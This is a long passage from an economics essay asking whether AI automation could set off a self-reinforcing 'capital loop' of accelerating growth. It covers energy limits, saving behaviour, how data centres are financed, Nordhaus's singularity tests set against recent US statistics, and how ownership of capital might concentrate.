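Davidson and Hadshar use the 5 percent level to estimate how many robots the Earth could support. If each robot used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, there would be enough energy for 100 trillion. But about half of the sunlight never reaches the ground, and a typical panel turns only about a fifth of the rest into electricity. To supply that many robots, such panels would have to cover half the planet, oceans included. In practice, solar power on Earth could therefore support far fewer than 100 trillion robots unless panels become much more efficient.

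Nuclear or fusion power would take up less space, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels add relatively little heat compared with other sources because they mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. A simple calculation of how much heat the Earth must radiate into space suggests that 10,000 terawatts of added heat, or 500 times present energy use, would warm the planet by about 5°C, before counting any feedback from the climate. Waste heat equal to all the incoming sunlight would warm it by more than 60°C.

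*The Industrial Explosion* says that the Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced significantly more energy than it receives from the Sun. By this calculation, serious damage would begin at less than a tenth of that level. Even so, a 500-fold increase in energy use leaves room for growth to accelerate for a very long time.

Greater efficiency would postpone the ceiling, but by much less when growth is fast. Suppose output per unit of energy rises by 2 percent a year. At 3 percent growth, energy use would take more than 900 years to match the sunlight reaching the Earth, instead of about 300. At 30 percent growth, the delay would be only about three years. For a long delay, efficiency would have to improve almost as fast as the economy grew.

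### Can value grow without energy?

Economic value can grow without more energy. A better novel takes no more power to print than a worse one, and people might pay much more for it. But the physicist Tom Murphy argued in 2022 that physical limits must end economic growth as well as growth in energy use.

One reason to agree is that everything in the economy would still depend on energy. If energy use stopped growing while the value of everything else rose a thousandfold, the price of energy would rise too. At the old price, energy would be such a tiny share of spending that a moderately rich buyer could purchase the whole supply, and everyone else would bid up the price to get the energy they needed. Like any weak link, energy would then take a larger share of income as it became scarcer. Growth could continue only as long as people found ways to get more value from the same amount of energy.

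An economy could also expand into space. Once it had used all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the Sun's total output would allow about 31 more doublings. After that, it would have to reach other stars, and no ship can travel faster than light. If settlers spread outwards at a constant speed, the volume they could reach would grow with the cube of time. Its yearly growth rate would be about 3 percent after 100 years but only 0.3 percent after 1,000. Expansion could therefore continue for a very long time, but it couldn't supply the resources for growth at a constant percentage rate, let alone accelerating growth.

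Anders Sandberg and David Manheim argue that, under known physics, value has an upper limit, even when defined much more broadly than economic output. Only a finite amount of matter and energy is within reach, and physical beings can store and compare only a finite amount of information. Such a limit rules out infinite output, but it is far too distant to stop growth from accelerating this century.

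## Would savers and buyers keep the loop going?

An economy that puts more of its output into factories has less left for food, holidays and houses. The capital loop therefore needs people willing to consume less than they could. It also needs buyers for what the machines produce, even though machines that replace workers take away the wages that now buy much of it.

### What savers would ask for

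Fast growth affects saving in two opposite ways. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have little reason to go without now. But machines that make an economy grow fast also pay high returns, which reward waiting. Economists combine the two effects in one rule:

interest rate = impatience + η × growth rate of consumption

Impatience is the return people would want for postponing consumption if they expected no growth. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If impatience is 2 percent, η is 2 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, savers want 6 percent interest. If consumption grew by 30 percent a year instead, they would want 62 percent.

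In the fully automated economy described earlier, a year's output is a third of the capital stock and 5 percent of the stock wears out each year, so capital returns about 28 percent. Under this rule, people would invest about 55 percent of output, and consumption would grow by 13 percent a year. If people were more reluctant to wait, with an η of 4, they would invest about 35 percent and growth would fall by about half, to about 7 percent, but the loop would continue.

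Trammell and Korinek argue that saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating if machines keep getting more productive. Suppose machines return 20 percent a year today and the return doubles every 35 years. Under the rule, with impatience at 2 percent and η at 2, consumption grows by 9 percent a year now, 19 percent after 35 years and 39 percent after 70. Consumption can't outgrow output for long, so output has to accelerate too, even if people save a smaller share of it.

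The exception is that people might lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer. If η also doubled every 35 years, growth would stay near 10 percent.

The argument also depends on whoever receives the returns continuing to invest. Trammell and Korinek note that economists have made different assumptions about who that would be. Berg and colleagues stress that people who live mainly off capital save more than people who live mainly off wages. Others have studied economies in which retirees, who want to spend soon, own most of the capital. These assumptions lead to nearly opposite forecasts.

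### A boom that leaves its capital behind

In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, Caballero (2026), an economist at MIT, assumes that owners of capital like being wealthy for its own sake. The richer they are, the lower the return they accept. Once the economy has settled down,

interest rate = impatience / (1 + θ × wealth)

where θ is the strength of the wish for wealth. Workers in the model own nothing and spend all their wages. When AI takes over some of their tasks, income shifts to the owners, who save more of it. Interest rates fall, and capital that wasn't worth keeping at the old rate becomes worth keeping. For a while, adding AI capital doesn't even reduce the return, because AI provides extra labour for the rest of the economy's equipment.

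As a result, the capital stock can settle at either of two levels, with a threshold between them. In Caballero's numerical example, which he doesn't fit to data, the threshold and the high level are 11 percent and 33 percent above the low level. His equations imply that output at the high level is 11 percent larger than at the low level and wages are 3.5 percent higher, although workers' share of income falls from 67 to 62 percent. The interest rate falls from 3.0 to 2.6 percent.

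Investors with accurate expectations would never take the economy from the low level to the high one, because owners who are not yet rich want a higher return than capital would pay at the high level. The economy crosses the threshold only if investors overestimate the returns to AI. Share prices then rise above the cost of building new capital, so firms build more of it. Interest rates rise during the boom, because owners have to postpone consumption to pay for the investment.

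The returns disappoint, and investors gradually correct their mistake. In the example, they begin by expecting an extra 5 percentage points of return a year. If that extra takes 20 years to halve, the capital stock passes the threshold before the optimism fades too far. Share prices still fall, but the economy settles at the high level. If it halves within a year, the optimism fades too soon to carry the economy to the threshold. Share prices crash, firms no longer replace all the capital that wears out, and the capital stock shrinks back to where it started.

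In May, Caballero described the boom as a rational equilibrium that lasts as long as investors' beliefs stay coordinated, but by July he had concluded that it depends on a mistake. He quotes Keynes, who wrote in 1931 that the investment of 1925 to 1929 had greatly enriched the world even though some of it was wasteful.

The model shows how over-optimism could fund an early part of the capital loop, but growth does not explode in it. Technology is fixed and the economy can use only so much AI, so even a successful boom raises output only once. The example also assumes that capital wears out slowly, at 5 percent a year, which leaves half of it after 14 years. Chips that lost a fifth of their value each year would lose half of it in about three years. A crash that came too early could still leave useful power lines and buildings, but much less computing hardware.

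Caballero finds that wages never fall below their starting level, whether the boom succeeds or fails. This result depends on AI capital becoming more plentiful without becoming more productive. In his equations, doubling the work done by each unit of AI capital would cut wages by about a fifth while firms are still free to add more units.

### When automation shrinks the savings that pay for it

A fall in wages matters more if workers do the saving. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) models an economy in which people work when young and live off their savings when old. Some workers write software, which accumulates and gradually replaces labour, while others do work that depends on empathy and dealing with people. In the Goodman Institute's *Are Robots Eating Our Lunch?* (2017), one of the economists explains that output booms at first and the people who create the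 robots earn large rewards, but robots eventually become so plentiful that everyone's wages fall. The young then save less, so the next generation has less capital.

*A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2018) presents the simplest form of the same mechanism. Savers can buy either machines that workers use or robots that need no workers. When robots improve, savers invest less in the machines that workers use, as in Trammell and Korinek's account of falling wages.

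In the example below, capital earns a third of income in the firms that employ people, and the young save 30 percent of their wages. At first, a robot produces twice what it cost over a generation. Then robots become twice as productive.

| | Before | When robots improve | A generation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 100 | 71 | 71 |
| Capital stock | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Retirees' consumption | 100 | 200 | 141 |
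| Output | 100 | 119 | 97 |

People who saved before the change and retire after it do best, because they earned the old wages and receive the new returns. Everyone born later earns less when young and has more when old. With these numbers, that is as bad for them as losing 13 percent of their consumption throughout life. Later generations lose whenever

capital share / (1 − capital share) > fraction of wages saved

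where the capital share is the one in firms that employ people. Here the left side is 0.5, so better robots do harm unless the young save at least half their wages.

Sachs and colleagues also show that redistribution can prevent the loss. If the government taxed retirees' capital income and used the money to restore young people's previous income, saving would recover. In the example, retirees would still consume 51 percent more than before robots improved. Benzell and colleagues warn that cruder policies, such as restricting the labour supply, can make matters worse.

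The capital loop can't keep going in this model because the people who receive the machines' output never reinvest it. Retirees spend everything they have and leave nothing to their children, and the young don't save a larger fraction of their income when returns rise. Trammell and Korinek's argument doesn't apply because it depends on the same investors persisting through time, while each generation in this model has to start again from its wages.

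A little reinvestment would change the outcome. After the improvement, capital returns four times its cost in a generation. If retirees passed on more than a quarter of that return as new capital, the stock would grow every generation even if the young saved nothing. If capital returned ten times its cost, more than a tenth would be enough. Firms also retain profits, which has the same effect.

The trap is therefore a greater danger with modest automation than with machines that multiply quickly. *Robots: Curse or Blessing?* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) similarly found cases where small improvements in robots did lasting harm while large ones helped.

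Whether saving falls depends on who gains. In *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times*, Sachs argues that shifting income from young to old would lower national saving, because the young save and the old draw on their savings. Shifting income from workers to rich families and companies would probably raise it. The difference in saving that Berg and colleagues stress supports Caballero's assumption for today's economy, but large pension holdings would make the shift away from workers less favourable to saving.

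### Who would buy the goods?

People often object that firms can't profit from replacing their workers, since nobody would be left to buy what they make. *Robots Are Us* can seem to support this, because it says people may be unable to buy what smart machines produce. In Sachs and colleagues' version, though, firms sell everything they make, and later generations are poorer because the economy has built less capital.

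Income from sales goes to either workers or owners, so lower wages leave more for owners. Suppose an economy makes goods worth 100. Workers earn 60 and spend it all. Owners receive 40, of which they consume 15 and invest 25. Automation then raises output to 120 and cuts wages to 30, which leaves owners with 90. Everything still sells if owners consume 30 and invest 60. Factories then make fewer family cars for workers, more yachts for owners, and more machine tools for investment.

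If owners consume 30 but invest only 45, goods worth 15 go unsold. Firms then cut production and lay off workers they could otherwise have employed profitably. This can cause a recession even when the economy's machines are better than ever.

Such a shortage of spending is usually temporary. When people want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates tend to fall, which discourages saving and makes more machines worth building. Governments can also spend more or give money to people who will spend it. A shortage could still last for years if interest rates were already close to zero, or if factories built for family cars were hard to convert. Rapid automation makes a long shortage more likely, because wages could fall faster than firms change their investment plans.

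The shortage would last only if owners wanted neither more consumption nor more capital at any interest rate. That is hard to reconcile with a capital loop in which new machines quickly pay for themselves. It could happen if owners already had all they wanted, as in Trammell and Korinek's exception. But people who like wealth for its own sake, as Caballero assumes, would keep investing.

So the loss of wage spending doesn't by itself stop the loop. Investment could even provide most of the demand, as it does among firms that trade only with one another. Displaced workers might still be unable to afford much, but that is a distribution problem, which can occur even when every factory runs at full capacity.

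### Who is paying for AI now

Money from outside the loop currently pays for much of the investment in AI. The largest technology companies first used cash from their operations, including established businesses such as advertising and online shopping. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) concluded in *Financing the AI boom* that planned spending had become so large that companies would have to rely more on debt. They expected a rapidly growing role for private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and other lenders outside banks and public bond markets.

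The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) reports that the companies running the largest data centres issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025. That is about a quarter of the $410 billion that the four biggest spenders invested that year. The comparison is rough, because some of the bonds may have replaced older debt and the two groups of companies may not match exactly. Most of the bonds run for more than five years, so some of the chips they paid for may be obsolete before the debt is due.

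Bonds are only part of the borrowing. Markus' Academy's *Data Centers*, a summary of a March 2026 talk by the finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, says technology companies increasingly rely on landlords and special-purpose vehicles. These separate companies can borrow to build a data centre and rent it to the technology company, which may then show less debt on its own accounts. In his slides, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues that such arrangements increase borrowing and make the risks harder to see, while protecting the technology companies' credit ratings.

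A fast-growing company may have to borrow even when its investments are succeeding. A company that earns 25 percent a year on its capital can grow by at most 25 percent a year out of its own earnings. To grow by 75 percent, it has to raise two thirds of the money elsewhere.

Suppliers can provide some of that money. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chip maker's products. The resulting data centre may be valuable, but the chip maker's $10 billion in sales aren't evidence that anyone wants to pay for the AI. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

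AI revenue eventually has to cover this spending. The four biggest companies plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026. If all of it went into AI equipment that lasted five years, and investors wanted 8 percent a year, the equipment would have to bring in about $183 billion a year after running costs. If running costs took half of revenue, customers would have to pay about $366 billion a year to use the equipment bought in that one year. If the companies kept investing at the same rate for five years, customers would have to pay about $1.8 trillion a year.

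Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, predicts that the AI boom will collapse. He puts planned investment in data centres at $5 trillion for 2026 to 2030 and argues that building ever larger systems won't lead to general intelligence. AI has since improved at paid freelance work, which is evidence against general pessimism about its abilities, but a capable system can still lose money if competition keeps its price low.

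*Updating our AI bubble call*, from the newsletter econjared, finds that spending and share prices are even further ahead of profits than in October 2025, when the newsletter first argued that AI shares were probably in a bubble. AI-related shares had risen by about a quarter in the meantime. One would expect this early in either of Caballero's booms, so it doesn't show which one investors are in.

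Companies' willingness to spend is also weak evidence, because firms expect high profits even in booms that later fail. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use this spending to infer how much growth firms expect, reasoning that firms that spend this much without expecting profits to keep pace risk bankruptcy.

### What repayment would look like

In *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (July 2026), Bazilian listed four signs that would support the investment: heavy use of the data centres, cash from operations, lenders who can absorb the debt, and sites that have power. He judged all four unresolved. Cash from operations is the most informative, because a company can fill a data centre by charging less than the service costs.

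A company could show whether its own investment pays for itself by reporting results separately for each year's equipment. The chips it installed in 2024, for instance, would have paid for themselves if, before they wore out, customers' payments covered their price plus electricity, staff and interest. Payments from AI companies that rely on investors' money should count only to the extent that those companies' own customers cover them. If new equipment kept passing this test as total investment grew, earnings from AI could gradually replace outside money.

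Even then, lenders could get their money back without the capital loop starting. A data centre's owner might repay them with advertising revenue taken from newspapers, which would add little to what the economy produces. The loop would require customers to pay for AI out of the extra output or cost savings it brings, and enough of that gain to go into building more machines.

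## Do current economic data show the loop starting?

If the capital loop were starting, national statistics should show it, perhaps years before AI investors got their money back. For instance, a growing share of income would go to capital, and output per worker would rise faster and faster. Nordhaus derived six such tests from his growth model, in which machines improve steadily and easily replace workers, and applied them to American data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2015.

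| What should happen | Why | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Otherwise the workforce limits output | Ambiguous: it was too close to 1 to tell |
| Productivity growth rises | This is what a singularity consists of | No: growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines do more of the work | Yes, but it would reach 80 percent only around 2100, give or take 20 years |
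| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Better machines help to build more machines | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | It improves faster than other capital | Yes, but it would take over a century to dominate |
| Productivity speeds up outside information technology | Industries that use the technology would benefit even if statisticians missed its improvement | No |

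In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income passes 80 percent, so he extended the trends behind the two positive tests to 80 percent. Both trends would take so long to get there, and the other tests were negative or ambiguous, so he concluded that a singularity was not near. In the introduction to the 2021 version, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he calls this conclusion tentative but says the tests can give early warning.

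The evidence on substitution between capital and labour has not become more favourable to a singularity since Nordhaus wrote. Most estimates of the elasticity are below 1. Jerbashian's European estimate for information capital is above 1, but Nordhaus had already found signs of this, except perhaps for equipment since 2000. The statistics used in the other tests have since changed.

### Productivity growth is back to average

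Nordhaus measured total factor productivity, which grew by 1.0 percent a year between 2000 and 2014. Figures for output per hour worked come out sooner, but they also rise when workers have more equipment. A boom in data centres could therefore raise output per hour even if technology were improving no faster than before.

Output per hour in American business outside farming rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, the slow period in which Nordhaus wrote. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the average since 1947 at 2.1 percent, so growth has only returned to normal.

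A few strong quarters of productivity growth are weak evidence of acceleration, because the rate can change sharply from quarter to quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8 percent two quarters later.

AI probably explains only a small part of the recovery. The average since 2019 was already 2.2 percent in figures through the end of 2025, so it hasn't risen as AI systems improved during 2026. In January 2026, ColoradoBiz's *US third quarter productivity growth unrevised* reported that economists thought AI investment was raising output while hiring slowed. But a new data centre counts as output when a company builds it, whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive.

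The test outside information technology addresses the possibility that these figures are unremarkable only because of mismeasurement. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that statisticians were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus accepts that they undercount some improvements, such as those in mobile phones, but says this matters mainly for things people buy for themselves. If a bakery's planning software is much better than official figures suggest, the bakery should still produce more bread per hour, and that gain would appear in the productivity statistics for baking.

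Factories don't yet show such an effect. Since 2019, output per hour in American manufacturing has risen by only 0.5 percent a year, compared with 2.1 percent a year since 1987, and total manufacturing output has grown by only 0.2 percent a year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports. That is a poor sign for the capital loop in particular, because the loop needs factories to make the machines, though many of the chips in American data centres are made abroad. Output of durable goods, which include machinery and computers, did grow by 3.6 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

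### Capital's share is rising, as it was before AI

Capital's share of income gives the strongest support for a singularity. Workers received 53.0 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, which The Tribune reports is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The bureau had earlier reported 52.8 percent for the second quarter, also a record low, so it has presumably revised that figure upwards.

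Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) puts workers' pay and benefits at 49.6% of national income in that quarter. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which they made up less than half.

Nordhaus's test counts all income that doesn't go to workers as capital's share. By that measure, capital's share is now 47 percent in nonfarm business. He estimated that it was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year. At that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2097, so more than a decade of new data has hardly changed the date he projected.

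The latest figures suggest a faster rise in capital's share. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives the workers' share as 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026, down 0.7 points in half a year. At that rate, capital's share would reach 80 percent around 2050. But half a year is too short to establish a trend, especially when revisions can change the figures by a few tenths of a point.

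Most of the decline in workers' share happened too early for today's AI to have caused it. Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* says workers received more than 64 percent in 2001. According to Phillips, their share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so at least 7 of the 11 points lost since 2001 were already lost by around 2010. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and manufacturing jobs moving abroad, and more recently to automation and possibly AI.

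Capital's share also overstates what owners can invest in more machines. Texas Border Business cites estimates that about 17 percent of income covers depreciation and another 10 percent goes to taxes. What remains, in profits, interest and rents, has risen from about 17 percent of income in 2000 to 22.6 percent. Computers and software need replacing often, so an economy that uses more of them will spend more on replacements. This raises capital's share without adding to the stock of machines.

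Even the part that owners keep may not reflect what machines contribute. Nordhaus's model assumes competition, but if firms gain the power to charge higher prices, their profits and capital's measured share rise even though an extra machine produces no more than before.

Wages could help distinguish these explanations. According to the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, wage growth should also accelerate under the published version of Nordhaus's tests. Hourly pay after inflation rose by only 1.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. A rising capital share with slow wage growth doesn't fit Nordhaus's path to a singularity. It is closer to Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which automation eventually pushes wages down, but more market power for firms or less bargaining power for workers would produce the same pattern.

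### Why computers can be everywhere and earn so little

In Nordhaus's data, information capital grew as a share of all capital mostly because firms accumulated software and other intellectual property. The share of computers and related equipment fell in the most recent period. Jones and Tonetti found that the share of income going to such equipment also fell, from 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent after the late 1990s.

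Computing's share of spending can fall even as its use grows rapidly. If the price of computing falls by 90% and firms use five times as much in response, they spend half as much on it as before. Economists weight each input by what firms spend on it, because that reflects how much an extra unit is worth to them. Computing can therefore improve greatly and become more widely used while its contribution to growth shrinks.

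Nordhaus compared prices and spending across 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Telephone, internet and similar services took a larger share as their prices fell, but he found no consistent pattern within that group.

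AI has almost certainly reversed the decline in computers' share of investment. The four biggest technology companies invested 84 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, far outpacing the economy as a whole. AI's role in the changes in productivity and capital's share is less clear.

However, part of the extra spending reflects higher prices for memory and other components. In Nordhaus's model, growth accelerates because computing keeps getting cheaper, so higher prices work against it. They can also make the test misleading. When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, firms can't easily replace computing with other inputs, so a higher price raises its share of spending. The test will be more informative when component prices fall again. If firms' total spending on equipment then rises despite the lower prices, computing is probably replacing other inputs easily.

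Even an investment boom on this scale has little effect on the ratio of capital to output. If America's capital is worth three years of output, or about $90 trillion, the $730 billion that the four companies plan to invest in 2026 equals about 0.8 percent of that. Some of the money is going abroad, and some of the equipment will wear out within a few years. Nordhaus's version of this test adjusts capital for quality, so it would show a change sooner if chips improved quickly, but AI equipment would still have to become a much larger share of all capital.

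### How much warning would the tests give?

In the simplest equation for a finite-time singularity, the growth rate doubles every time the remaining time halves. An economy growing at 2 percent would therefore reach 4 percent halfway to the singularity. If economists couldn't recognise anything smaller than a doubling of growth, they would have 50 years' warning of a singularity a hundred years away, but only five years' warning of one ten years away. They might need two or three of those five years to rule out an ordinary recovery.

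Nordhaus's dates for a singularity assume that the trends continue in a straight line, but they would steepen if the loop sped up. With his elasticity of 1.25 and capital earning half of income, capital's share would rise by about half a point a year if effective capital per worker grew by 10 percent a year, and by 1.5 points if it grew by 30 percent. Whether the loop will speed up is the point in dispute, and his dates assume that it won't.

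Growth might also explode before capital's share gets near 80 percent. *Failed Singularity Model* notes that Nordhaus's model of a singularity is far from the only possible one. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' model, growth can explode once machines do about 13 percent of the work in every sector. Capital would then earn only about 48 percent of income, including income from the machines that had replaced workers. Capital's share is already 47 percent today, but most of that comes from buildings, ordinary equipment and profits unrelated to AI, so it doesn't mean the economy is close to that point.

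Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation gives a further reason for caution. Its three versions look alike for about 75 years, but only the one in which people permanently keep some tasks rules out explosive growth for good. Evidence about the tasks people still do might reveal an economy's path sooner than growth statistics would.

In Jones and Tonetti's other simulation, where all machines improve as quickly as computers have, growth starts at 4.2 percent and exceeds 6 percent within ten years. American output per hour has grown by only 2.2 percent a year since 2019, so the economy as a whole hasn't been on that path, though it could still move onto it later.

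Research is harder to observe than production. If AI were greatly speeding up AI development, the first effects would occur in a few laboratories whose staff and output are a tiny part of the economy. The laboratories' own figures on automated research could therefore change a lot before national statistics did.

Participants in *Are we approaching the singularity?* disagreed about how much weight the tests deserve. One argued that the tests rely on a short period and on strong assumptions about how technology develops. He still took slow productivity growth as evidence against an early singularity, because periods of stagnation tend to last, and he thought the present one might mean a delay of at least 20 to 40 years. This inference is reasonable if growth continues to depend on the same things, but machines that could do research would change what it depends on.

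### What investors and AI researchers expect

Interest rates might give earlier warning than output because they respond to expectations. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. The saving rule from the previous section implies that people who expect to be far richer will lend only at a high rate. People who expect AI to kill everyone will also demand a high rate, because they have little reason to save. Low long-term rates therefore suggest that investors expect neither outcome.

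With impatience at 1 percent and an η of 1, expected growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent. In 2025, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2.5 percent, which is consistent with ordinary growth.

Investors could still think explosive growth fairly likely. If they saw a 10 percent chance that annual growth would jump to 30 percent in ten years and stay there, the price of a thirty-year bond would fall by about 10 percent, because its fixed payment would be worth very little to its owner in such a rich future. That would add only about 0.35 percentage points to the bond's yearly interest rate. A 50 percent chance would add about 2.3 points. Present rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of an explosion, but they can't show whether investors have dismissed the idea.

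Rates also move for other reasons. The same bonds had yields below zero in 2021, and much of the later rise came from central banks' fight against inflation and from government borrowing. Investors could also be wrong about AI, and anyone who knew better might have to wait many years to profit from betting against them.

A more basic objection is that expected growth might not reduce saving. Workers who feared losing their wages to machines would want to save more, pushing interest rates down. The wealthy owners in Caballero's model would also accept lower returns as they got richer. Rates could therefore stay moderate even if investors expected output to grow very fast.

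AI researchers have given explosive progress a substantial chance. In 2022, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and received 738 responses. One question asked how likely it was that global technological improvement would dramatically increase, for example by a factor of ten, as a result of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Assuming such machines existed, the median answers were 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty.

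The question was about technology, though, and weak links could keep output from growing as fast as technology improved. It also assumed full automation, which is the hardest part of the loop to achieve. People who build AI systems also have no special knowledge of how economies respond to them.

### Figures to watch

Any of the figures below could change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a change in just one would be weak evidence. If several reached the values in the third column together, that would be hard to explain without something like the capital loop. The values in the last column are evidence against the loop having started, but they don't rule out a later start. All the thresholds are rough.

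| Indicator | Latest value | Would count for the loop | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour, US nonfarm business | 2.2 percent a year since 2019 | Above 4 percent for five years, and rising | Stays near 2 percent |
| Capital's share of income, US nonfarm business | 47 percent | Rises by more than 1 point a year for five years | Rises by half a point a year or less |
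| Computers' share of US business income | 3.0 percent in figures published in 2024 | Passes 4.3 percent while computing gets cheaper | Falls whenever computing gets cheaper |
| Growth of output per hour, US manufacturing | 0.5 percent a year since 2019 | Above 4 percent for five years | Stays below 1 percent |
| Thirty-year real interest rate, US | About 2.5 percent in 2025 | Above 5 percent without a surge in government borrowing | Stays between 2 and 3 percent |

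## Would ownership, spending and law keep the economy tied to human wants?

Growth figures like these could all be evidence of the capital loop without showing whether people benefit from it. The simplest reason to expect people to benefit is that they own the machines. Even if nobody had a job, the profits would belong to people, who could spend or invest them, and firms that made things nobody wanted would lose money, as they do now.

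A small share of a huge economy could also be enough to live well. World output is about $120 trillion a year, or $15,000 per person. Suppose labour's share of income falls to 1 percent, everyone earns the same wage, and capital receives the rest. The table shows yearly income per person under three patterns of ownership. In the last one, all capital is owned in the same proportions as American shares. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that the poorer half of households hold 1 percent of those shares.

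| Size of the economy | Everyone owns an equal part of all capital | Everyone owns an equal part of a tenth of it | Poorer half, if capital is spread like American shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | $30,000 | $3,300 | $900 |
| 10 times | $150,000 | $16,000 | $4,500 |
| 100 times | $1.5 million | $164,000 | $45,000 |

In an economy 100 times larger, even the people in the last column would receive three times today's average. If the economy had only doubled, they would live on about $2.50 a day. Ownership therefore matters most if wages collapse before the economy has grown much. In Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, wages collapse after about three years.

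The table also assumes that owners can spend everything they receive. Owners who did that would steadily lose ground to those who reinvested.

### Why the biggest savers would own nearly everything

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when each extra machine earned less than the last and raised wages, which limited inequality. But they think full automation would remove that limit.

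Suppose capital returns 20 percent a year. One group reinvests 90 percent of its income, so its wealth grows by 18 percent a year. Everyone else reinvests half, so their wealth grows by 10 percent. If the big savers start with 1 percent of all wealth, they own 25 percent after 50 years and 92 percent after 100. By then the others are almost 14,000 times as rich as at the start, but most of the economy builds whatever the big savers want to invest in. Capital ends up with the people who spend the smallest share of their income, so competition among human owners has some of the effect that Pueyo expected from competition among firms.

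Owners can also stop their heirs from spending. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to family trusts and foundations that commit to spending slowly. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but one that spends the minimum and earns a 30 percent return still grows by about 25 percent. Although people would have set up these funds, no living person could decide to consume the funds' assets.

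To prevent this concentration, Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital, ideally worldwide, with heavy taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. If only one country taxed capital, investors would put their new machines elsewhere, and they could do so faster in a fast-growing economy. An investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries and reinvests all returns in the untaxed one needs around a decade to have twice as much there as in the taxed one if capital returns 5 percent a year, but no more than a year if it returns 100 percent.

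The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the tax in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He argues that capital can grow without limit only if each extra machine keeps earning enough to cover both its loss in value and the return savers require for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers require 3 percent, machines have to earn 33 percent a year forever. He also argues that a tax on capital would fall on workers. Savers would fund fewer machines until the after-tax return rose back to what they require, and workers with fewer machines would produce and earn less.

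His point about workers is a good reason not to tax capital heavily during the transition, as long as more machines still raise wages. It is a weaker reason in an economy like Restrepo's, where wages no longer depend on the number of machines. A limit on total capital also wouldn't keep ownership from concentrating. If returns settle at the lowest rate that the most patient savers accept, everyone else would rather spend than save, so the most patient still end up with the capital.

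The economist Tyler Cowen would rather tax good homes, luxuries and health care than capital. In Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), he quotes Tom Holden's objection that when capital is essentially the only input, taxing it permanently lowers the growth rate. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth. If capital returned 20 percent a year and owners reinvested everything, a 2 percent annual tax on capital, spent on consumption, would leave the economy less than half as large after 50 years as it would be without the tax, but still almost 4,000 times its starting size.

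Cowen also argues that an owner who hoarded all the world's output would make no profit, so prices would have to fall until other people could buy it. But investment can replace those people's spending, just as it can replace lost wage spending.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks inequality among people is the wrong worry, because a very small tax could support everyone in a world that rich. He is more concerned that Trammell and Patel take for granted that people will keep owning the capital and that property rights will survive.

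### What happened to the landowners

Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most capital and dominated politics in much of the world. Within one or two centuries they lost that dominance, in many countries without violence. The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects something similar to happen to people who live off machines.

Millidge gives several reasons. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and owning land didn't help anyone pick the right ones. Today's investors would also struggle to buy a share of everything, because much of the growth happens in young firms that outsiders can't invest in. Each round of growth therefore leaves part of the gains with newcomers. If newcomers took 10 percent of all ownership in each round, the original owners would hold about 12 percent after 20 rounds. Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do,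 and he expects this gap to widen when AI runs the company.

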